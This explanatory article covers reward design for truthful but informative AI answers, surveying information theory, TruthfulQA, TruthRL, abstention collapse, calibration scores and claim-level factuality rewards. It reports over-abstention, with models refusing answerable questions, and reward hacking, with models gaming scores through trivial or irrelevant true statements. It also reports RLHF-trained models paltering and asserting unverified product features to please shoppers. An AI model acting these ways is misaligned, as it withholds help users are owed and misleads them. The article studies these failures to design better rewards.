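# Reward design for truthful but non-trivial AI outputs

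## Why a reward for truth alone favours trivial statements

Reward design is the part of machine learning concerned with scoring an AI system's behaviour so that the system learns to do what its developers want. The score, called the reward, is a number that a program or a person assigns to each output. The system's policy is its rule for turning an input into an output. In a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the policy gives a probability for every possible next word, given the words so far. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of outputs, the developers' software scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring outputs a little more probable and the rest a little less. This cycle repeats many times. Because the update depends only on the score, training will tend to drift towards any output that scores well without doing what the developers wanted,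 which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose developers give a system one point for a true statement and nothing for a false one, and users keep asking when various bridges opened. An exact date is right perhaps seven times in ten, while "The bridge is a structure" is always true. Over many updates, training shifts probability from exact dates to statements like this, until the system answers every question with one and gets a perfect score.

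Truthfulness is ordinarily defined as not stating falsehoods, and *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for AI systems on this basis. The target is deliberately narrow, and a system can almost always meet it by staying silent. Because a system that makes no statements would meet it trivially, the paper also asks developers to raise both the probability that whatever a system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked. TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite popular misconceptions, scores informativeness separately from truth for the same reason.

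### Four kinds of worthless truth

Informativeness is how much a statement narrows down what the reader wanted to know. A true statement is trivial when it narrows down nothing, giving its intended reader no information they lacked or asked for. Statements can be trivial in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

A true answer to "When did the bridge open?" can be trivial in four ways. It can be obvious, like "It is a structure", which the reader already knew. It can be vague, like "It opened at some point in the modern era", which rules out so little that it could hardly have been false. It can be repetitive, like a correct decade stated three times in different words, which earns three points if the reward adds one per true sentence. It can also be irrelevant, like an exact count of the bridge's rivets. Irrelevance is harder to detect than the others because the count may be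 new to the reader, precise and difficult to obtain. A developer can detect obvious and repeated statements by comparing them with what the reader already has, and vague ones by checking how much they exclude, but detecting irrelevant ones requires considering the question.

Surprisal is the usual measure of how much a statement excludes. It is the negative logarithm of the statement's prior probability, which is the probability the reader would have given it beforehand. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A statement with a prior probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain one carries 0.

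The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) applied such a measure to sentences in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their running example is a census of three people (call them Kim, Robin and Sasha) that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Four combinations for each of three people make 64 possible outcomes, and the content of a sentence consists of the outcomes it rules out. "Kim is male and young, and Robin is female and young" rules out 60 of the 64. "Kim is female" rules out 32. "Kim is male or young, or Robin is female or young, or Sasha is female or old" rules out only one. If all 64 outcomes are equally likely, the three sentences carry 4 bits, 1 bit and about 0.02 bits. The third is the extreme case of a vague truth, because a factual claim must rule out at least one outcome.

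Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure also handles repetition correctly. They define the information a new sentence adds as the information in the sentence and the receiver's existing knowledge combined, minus the information in the existing knowledge alone. When the existing knowledge implies the new sentence, the difference is zero, so stating the decade a second time adds no information.

By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, "17 × 19 = 323" carries zero information, and so does any theorem relative to its axioms, because their theory assumes an ideal receiver with a perfect memory who knows all of logic and mathematics. They acknowledged that the same sentences might carry a great deal of information for some people in a psychological sense, which their theory left aside. What counts as obvious therefore depends on the assumed reader, and an ideal reader is the wrong one for most purposes.

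The problem is worse at the upper end of the scale. If a sentence's content is what it rules out, a contradiction has the most content because it rules out everything. "Kim is male and Kim is not male" excludes all 64 outcomes, so its probability is zero and its surprisal is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and called such a sentence "too informative to be true". This was reasonable for their purpose, since they were measuring what sentences assert and had said that truth was no part of it. But a developer who rewarded an AI system for each bit of content, regardless of truth, would encourage contradictions and wildly specific claims, so content alone is no better a goal than truth alone.

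One solution is to build truth into the measure of informativeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a measure by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who scores a statement by its distance Θ from an exact description of the situation, with informativeness equal to 1 − Θ². Θ runs from −1 for a contradiction, through 0 for a perfectly accurate statement, to 1 for a tautology (a sentence true whatever happens, such as "it opened or it did not"). Informativeness is therefore highest for a perfectly accurate statement and zero for a contradiction or a tautology. This removes the paradox, but whoever computes the score must already know the situation exactly, and a system that is uncertain of its answer does not. The same entry also illustrates the problem with treating truth as all or nothing. If exactly 200 people will attend an event,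 the false statement that 201 will come is more useful to the caterer than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will.

### Putting a price on error

The alternative is to treat truth and content as separate goods and decide how much of one to trade for the other. William James gave inquirers two commandments, "Believe truth! Shun error!", and *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) takes up his point that they conflict. Someone who cares only about avoiding error can do so by believing nothing. James argued in 1896 that leaving a question open is itself a decision, and that it also risks losing the truth.

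Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, turned this into a programme with *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes its key element as the reconstruction of the theory of knowledge in terms of decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. Accepting a claim is a bet in which the inquirer stands to gain information but risks importing an error. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies truth and information as the basic values in Levi's model, and both matter when an inquirer decides how far to go beyond the evidence. On Olsson's account, the inquirer seeks new information that is free of error, so repeating what is already known does not qualify. Levi also held that someone torn between two conflicting views can always retreat to what the views have in common, though this means giving up some information.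 For example, a system unsure whether a bridge opened in March 1931 or May 1934 can still say that it opened in the 1930s.

An invented bridge with invented numbers shows how the bet works. (The arithmetic is a simplification in Levi's spirit and not his own formula.) The reader knows that the bridge opened on a Sunday somewhere in a span of eighty years, and asks when. The system can make one of three claims:

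- Claim A, "it is a structure", is certain and carries 0 bits.
- Claim B names the decade. There are eight to choose from, so it carries 3 bits, and on the system's evidence it is 95% likely to be true.
- Claim C names the exact day. Eighty years contain a little over 4,000 Sundays, so it carries about 12 bits, and it is 70% likely to be true.

The number of bits a statement conveys depends on how probable the reader thought it was beforehand. This is a different probability from the statement's chance of being right, which depends on the evidence available to the system.

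A reward for truth alone gives A an expected score of 1, B 0.95 and C 0.70, so it favours A. Adding a penalty for falsehoods does not change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* gives the simplest scheme of this kind, which assigns a fixed positive value to believing a truth and a negative one to believing a falsehood. The safest claim still scores highest under this scheme because every truth earns the same. To favour more informative claims, the reward for a truth has to increase with its content.

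Suppose the reward is the number of bits if the claim is true and −k if it is false. The expected reward is then 0 for A, 0.95 × 3 − 0.05k = 2.85 − 0.05k for B, and 0.70 × 12 − 0.30k = 8.4 − 0.3k for C.

| Penalty k | A: a structure | B: the decade | C: the exact day | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.35 | 5.40 | C |
| 40 | 0 | 0.85 | −3.60 | B |
| 60 | 0 | −0.15 | −9.60 | A |

C is best for any k below about 22, B for k between 22 and 57, and A above 57. The right value of k can't be derived mathematically, because it depends on how much harm a mistake does. Getting the day wrong matters less to a tourist than to a lawyer with a filing deadline. A developer who keeps raising the penalty to eliminate false statements will eventually get trivial answers such as "it is a structure".

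The system's estimates of its own reliability matter as much as the penalty. If the decade were 90% likely instead of 95%, B, the middle option, would not be the best choice at any penalty. C would be best up to k = 28, and the trivial answer would be best beyond that.

This reward discourages contradictions, which have infinite content but are never true and so always receive the penalty. It also discourages obvious, vague and repeated statements, provided that someone tracks what the reader already knows. But it treats a date that is wrong by one day like one that is wrong by fifty years, which is the same problem the caterer had.

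This reward does not discourage irrelevant claims, because bits measure rarity, not usefulness. Suppose a claim D gives the number of rivets in the bridge, with 65,536 equally likely values and a reliable survey behind it. D carries 16 bits and is 99% likely to be true, so its expected reward is 15.84 − 0.01k, which beats all three other claims at every penalty up to 1,584. No value of k helps a reader who asked for a date. And since the bits of independent statements add up, an answer would get a high reward for including many rare, true statements that do not address the question.

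### Why human approval does not settle it

Developers could replace the formulas with human judgement. A human reader would mark down "it is a structure" at once, and the answer about rivets soon after. Developers have trained chatbots this way for years, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the traditional version, they fine-tune a model on example answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on that reward model.

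Rewarding approval does prevent the crudest trivial truths, but people who ask a question usually cannot check the answer, so they approve of answers that seem informative when they read them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a model in *Machine Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth, and they distinguish four forms. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid any firm statement ("studies suggest our product may help"). Paltering is the use of literally true statements to mislead, as when a salesman cites a fund's strong past returns but omits its risks. Unverified claims are confident assertions without supporting evidence. Empty rhetoric and weasel words are similar to obvious and vague statements, and a fact-checker would find little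 to object to in either.

The main experiment used a simulated marketplace. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a shopper saw only the prices of three products, while the AI assistant had a full or partial list of their features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario, in which the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about that feature. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

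After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper gives as a rise of 48%, but the model became less candid. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it conveyed this in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. The share of these cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model does not seem to have become confused about the facts, because its claims came to follow its internal probabilities less closely. Liang and colleagues measured this with an index on which 0 means that claims follow those probabilities closely and 1 means no relation, and it rose from 0.379 to 0.665.

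All four forms of bullshit became more common. The reported rises are 39.8% for empty rhetoric, 26.8% for weasel words, 57.8% for paltering and 55.6% for unverified claims, apparently in percentage points of all answers. But the marketplace was built to set honesty against pleasing the customer, and the effect was much smaller elsewhere. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios across 100 assistant roles, each form rose by roughly 7 to 10 points (the paper's text and chart differ slightly). On questions about politics, the rises ranged from 4.1 points for paltering to 9.8 for weasel words.

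Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each form harmed shoppers by regressing the value of their purchases on which forms an answer contained. Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm before or after RLHF. Weasel words did slight harm before RLHF and none after it. Unverified claims and paltering did the most harm. The coefficient for unverified claims barely changed with RLHF, from −0.58 to −0.53, while the one for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, making it the most harmful of the four. On this evidence, a misleading truth is much worse than a trivial one. But a measure based on purchases doesn't capture the time a reader wastes on an empty answer, or the question that goes unanswered.

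This evidence comes from one training recipe applied to two models from 2023 and 2024, and a reward based on shoppers' ratings after the product arrived might have the opposite effect. The counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI's o3-mini did the labelling and matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The raters themselves agreed only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model trained on such votes to penalise empty statements would therefore learn mostly noise.

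## Short answers: how much credit to give "I don't know"

A short factual question with a known answer leaves little room for trivial truths, because a grader can compare the output with the reference answer. "It is a structure" earns no credit when the correct answer is a date. The only safe output left is "I don't know", which asserts nothing false and can even be useful, because it lets the reader know to look elsewhere. But a model that always gives this answer is worthless, so developers have to decide how much credit abstention should get relative to right and wrong answers.

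### TruthfulQA and its two scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that people are prone to answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. This holds even when the model could have given the right answer under another prompt, because researchers had no reliable way to establish what a model knows. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately.

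Evaluators chose from a list of labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1. "I have no comment" scored 1.0 for truth. For informativeness, it scored 1.0 on an unanswerable question, such as who won the 2032 presidential election, and 0.1 on an answerable one. That 0.1 fell between the scores for a tautology, such as answering the mirror question with "You smash a mirror" (1.0 for truth, 0.0 for informativeness), and a vague truth, such as "Voodoo dolls have many uses" (0.2 for informativeness).

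The second score changed the ranking. Lin and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and prompt, mostly using versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and open imitations of it. The table shows the results for five of these combinations and the human participant.

| Model | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 8.0% |
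| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, "long-form" prompt | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, standard prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Human | 94% | 87% |

UnifiedQA's smallest version ranked second on truth but last on truth and informativeness together. The long-form prompt, which asked GPT-3 to continue a blog post, ranked eleventh on truth and first on the combined measure. The "helpful" prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Compared with the standard prompt, it nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true and informative by only about three percentage points.

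The paper's best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. Within GPT-3, true answers fell from 37.0% in the smallest version to 20.4% in the largest. But answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%, so much of the small model's lead came from uninformative answers. These models are long obsolete, but anyone who scores truthfulness still has to decide whether to give such answers credit.

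### When answering beats abstaining

TruthfulQA could report two numbers, but a training reward has to be a single number, so it must give abstention a specific value.

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. It gets 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one, and gets a points for abstaining. Its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p)k. Answering is better when this exceeds a, that is, when p > (a + k)/(1 + k).

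| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

The fourth and fifth rows share the threshold 0.75 because they are the same scheme in different units. Subtracting half a point from every reward in the fourth row and doubling the result gives the fifth. Credit for abstaining and a penalty for errors are therefore interchangeable, and only the gaps between the three rewards matter.

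The first row is ordinary exam marking. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so under this scheme a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, persist through the later stages of training. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

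Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, and give 0 for abstaining. With k = t/(1 − t) and a = 0, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its own expression, t/(1 − t).

Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty suits every user and application. If a test leaves it unstated, a cautious model will score higher under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers can't agree on which is better. One model can adapt to every threshold if the instructions state it. An auditor can then test for what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration by varying the threshold and checking whether the model's error rate changes accordingly.

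Their proposal concerns tests, not training rewards, and they concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer. A model that can't reliably give the exact day of the birthday might still be able to answer "sometime in autumn". The reader might find that useful, but three-way marking has no category for it.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the scheme with a threshold of 0.5, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average.

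Consider a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under a binary reward, which gives −1 to anything that isn't correct, both get −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-way reward the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention. More generally, the average is above zero when right answers outnumber wrong ones and below zero when they don't. Abstention, at zero, loses ground in the first case and gains it in the second. This is the threshold of 0.5 again, now as a property of sampled groups. (Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that discourages abstention, but by their formula this also requires the right answers to outnumber the wrong ones.)

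They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. A larger model judged each answer against a reference answer.

The comparison methods fall into two groups. Ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and the binary reward give the model no specific lesson in when to abstain. The others do. R-Tuning samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the question "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and fine-tunes on the result. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) does something similar with the model's own reasoning, and RLKF uses reinforcement learning to teach refusal of unknown questions. These are the results for Llama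 on CRAG with documents, where the abstention rate is whatever remains after right and wrong answers:

| Method | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Human feedback | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
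| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points, a trade most users would accept. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

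The results are less favorable when the models answer without documents. Llama's average accuracy over the four sets fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while its hallucinations fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its abstentions rose from 14.8% to 48.5%. Qwen's accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, and its abstentions reached 68.5%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Qwen abstained 91% of the time.

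Wei and colleagues summarise performance as accuracy minus hallucination rate, so a system that abstains on every question scores zero. On MuSiQue, the TruthRL models scored between −0.6 and −7.7, depending on the model and whether it had documents. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten all of them, and it would also have beaten the untrained Llama on the four-set average. This ranking makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because abstaining is then better than answering when errors are more common. But the combined score doesn't show whether a model abstains mainly when it would be wrong or on almost every question, so reports need to include the abstention rate too.

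### What the price of abstention buys

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, again using Llama on CRAG with documents. The thresholds in this table come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

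The model responded in the direction the formula predicts. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 points of abstentions, nearly all of which replaced wrong answers. Raising it to +0.5 added another 9.7 points, of which 6.1 replaced correct answers and 3.6 replaced wrong ones, as expected when a higher threshold makes the model give up answers that are more likely to be right. The exact differences may partly be noise, since these are separate training runs.

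Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but this depends on their summary score, which also values abstention at 0. If users value an abstention at half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The experiment supports matching the training reward to the value users place on abstention, which need not be 0.

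The grader mattered more than any of these settings. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model hallucinated on only 3.6% of questions, but it abstained on about 96% and got almost none right. This is probably because a rigid checker rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. Answering then rarely earns a reward, even when the model knows the answer, so "I don't know" becomes the best available output. The judging model had limits too, because its instructions required a number to match the reference almost exactly. It would probably have marked the correct decade as an error when the question asked for a year.

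### Refusing questions the model could answer

A question can be unanswerable because it lacks necessary information, or it can be too hard for a given model at a given stage of training. Rewarding abstention has caused problems with both kinds of question.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, rewarding it for refusing the unanswerable ones and for explaining what was missing. With no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model was best at refusing unanswerable ones, but false refusals rose substantially and accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty restored the accuracy. A penalty of 1 led to fewer false refusals and more correct answers than a penalty of 0.5, though no setting was best on both kinds of question. The penalty also requires training questions that someone has already sorted into answerable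 and unanswerable.

Fixed rewards can also make the model stop answering altogether. *KARL* (2026) traces this to how GRPO compares answers. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO reinforces abstention in every such group as long as abstaining earns more than an error, so fine adjustments to the reward will not prevent the problem. As abstention spreads, the model samples fewer attempts. Once every sample for a question is "I don't know", every reward equals the group average and learning stops. The model then never samples the right answer that would have reversed the trend.

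*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) gives a theory of the same collapse, including how the "KL anchor", the penalty developers usually add to keep a model close to its original behaviour, can fail to pull the model back. The paper presents its results as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A scoring rule that gives a finished model the right incentives about when to answer can still give the wrong ones during training, because p is low for everything the model has yet to learn.

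TruthRL's main runs did not collapse. Its Llama model already answered nearly half of the CRAG questions correctly when it had documents, so many groups would have contained correct answers to compare with the abstentions. The run with the rule-based checker, where recognised correct answers were presumably rare, ended much as *KARL* describes. This comparison suggests that whether the same reward leads to collapse depends on how often the model answers correctly at the start and how reliably the grader identifies correct answers, though the experiments were not designed to test this.

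Several remedies vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) lets developers tune it. *TIAR* (2026) ties it to the question's difficulty, estimated from the model's own sampled attempts. Abstaining earns +1 if all the attempts fail, 0 if half of them succeed and −1 if all of them do. These values lie on the line 1 − 2p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so it still has the higher expected reward exactly when p exceeds 0.5. The scheme therefore changes how hard training pushes on very easy and very difficult questions, but not the threshold at which the model should switch from abstaining to answering.

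*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which covers models that search for information, also gives a larger reward for refusing questions that the model tends to get wrong. It caps that reward to discourage the model from giving up early on difficult questions. It also measures the refusal rate in each training batch, lowering the reward towards −1 when the model refuses far more often than its estimated ability warrants and raising it towards +1 when the model refuses far too rarely. This directly counters the collapse, but the target refusal rate depends on an estimate of the model's ability, and a poor estimate would hold the model to the wrong rate.

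### Scoring stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and give the probability that it is right, such as 70%. A model is calibrated if its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Users or software can then choose how much confidence to require for each use. For example, a law office could discard answers that a tourist would accept.

To train such a model, developers need a score that the model maximises by stating its confidence honestly. The usual choice is based on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence, q, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLCR that subtracts the Brier score from an ordinary point for correctness,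 so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If a model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.7, honest confidence earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

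The point for correctness is essential. Without it, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 0 or 1. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward calibration alone encourage this, particularly in larger models. Some honest scoring rules also fail as replacements for the Brier score, even with the added point. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. With a point added for correctness, it gives an honestly reported answer with a 50% chance of being right about −0.19 on average, using natural logarithms, while a deliberate error with zero confidence gets 0.

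Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for a reward based on correctness alone. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward. On six question sets not used in training, the model's calibration error was 0.40 before training. The correctness reward raised it to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. Instructing the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

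Calibration also has a trivial solution, however. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and states 62.1% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell good answers from bad. The Brier score penalises this, and such a model would score about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR is better, but by far less than the calibration figures suggest. Similarly, given one right and one wrong answer, RLCR assigned the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

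Wei and colleagues object that a calibrated model that always answers will still produce falsehoods on questions beyond its knowledge. This objection is stronger when readers ignore the model's stated confidence than when software acts on it. The theoretical paper on collapse favours a repair close to RLCR, in which the model reports its confidence and has no abstain action that it could learn to overuse, provided that the reward weights correctness more heavily than calibration.

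All of these rewards depend on someone else choosing the question. A model can raise p on a fixed question only by knowing more or reasoning better, but if it may choose its own claims, it can also raise p by choosing easier ones. RLCR gives a reward of p², so stating "17 × 19 = 323" with 100% confidence gets the full point every time, as does any other claim that is certain to be true. The three-way reward gives the same statement +1, and a calibration reward alone gives it a perfect score. For the invented bridge, RLCR would give 1 for "it is a structure", 0.90 for the decade and 0.49 for the exact day.

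Requests for longer answers give the model much of this freedom. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. If a model can offer twenty independent facts about a person, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all twenty are right is about 36%. Under the three-way reward, it should therefore decline to answer rather than write a biography with all twenty. A one-fact biography has an expected reward of 0.9, and each additional fact lowers the expected reward.

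## Long answers: Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

A reward for long answers needs to give partial credit, because long answers are rarely all true or all false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They therefore split each answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable piece of information, and report factual precision, the share of those claims that the evidence supports. A biography with nineteen supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 95% instead of zero.

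Researchers at Meta later built a training reward on counts of this kind. They found that a model could raise the count with true statements that did not answer the question.

### From an answer to a list of claims

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of atomic claims for each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators marked each claim as irrelevant to the request, supported by English Wikipedia, or not supported. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT's own biographies, 58.3% for ChatGPT's, and 71.5% for those of PerplexityAI, which searches the web. The annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks the claims, and reported that its error rate was below 2%.

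The human version penalised irrelevance to some extent. The published scores can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims stay in the total and count as misses. PerplexityAI had the highest share of irrelevant claims, 14.8%, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. An automatic checker that tests only whether the evidence supports a claim doesn't apply this penalty.

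FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumption. For the invented bridge, "it is a structure" would count as much as the opening date.

Splitting an answer into claims can even create trivial truths that the answer did not state separately. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, looked at the claims extracted by SAFE, an earlier checker, and found "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes" among them. From one description of a museum, SAFE had produced four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Their own checker, VeriScore, works in three steps:

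1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "he" refer to. It lists only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
2. The software enters each claim into Google Search and collects up to ten results.
3. A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim.

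Human raters compared the two extraction methods 360 times and preferred SAFE's list only 26 times. But a claim that VeriScore marks as unsupported is not necessarily false. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. A reward based on VeriScore will therefore discourage true but poorly documented claims along with false ones, which further pushes a model toward well-known generalities.

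### Why recall is hard to define

A model can raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were less accurate than early ones, so cutting an answer short would usually improve its score. The standard remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the facts in a complete answer that the model's answer includes. Calculating it requires a list of those facts, which nobody has for a request like "Tell me about this hospital". Min and colleagues left recall to future work.

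VeriScore replaces the missing list with a number, K, the median number of claims that a pool of models makes when answering questions of the same type. An answer's recall is its number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Suppose K is 20. A short answer with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. An answer with 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.89.

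*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this as its main measure, with K based on supported claims instead of all extracted claims. But K depends on how much other models tend to write, so adding a few wordy models to the pool could raise K and lower every model's recall. The measure also doesn't consider which facts an answer contains, so any 20 supported claims would earn full recall in the example.

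In the Meta paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call K a "semi-arbitrary constant". They also object that recall can exceed 1, though the formula in *VERISCORE* prevents this. They instead report the number of supported claims, which they call the detail level.

### The three-term reward

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers train these models mostly on mathematics and code, and the models seemed to be getting worse at facts. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

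The reward for an answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

- F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the total number of claims, both counted by VeriScore.
- F/(T + 1) is precision with 1 added to the denominator, so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero.
- log(1 + F) rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.
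- J is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ (lambda) and μ (mu) are weights that the developers choose.

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The second term rewards detail because an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. The third rewards relevance because a model can also add correct facts that don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. They saw a milder version in an early experiment. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave many correct facts about immigration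 law. Such an answer would score highly on both precision and detail under VeriScore.

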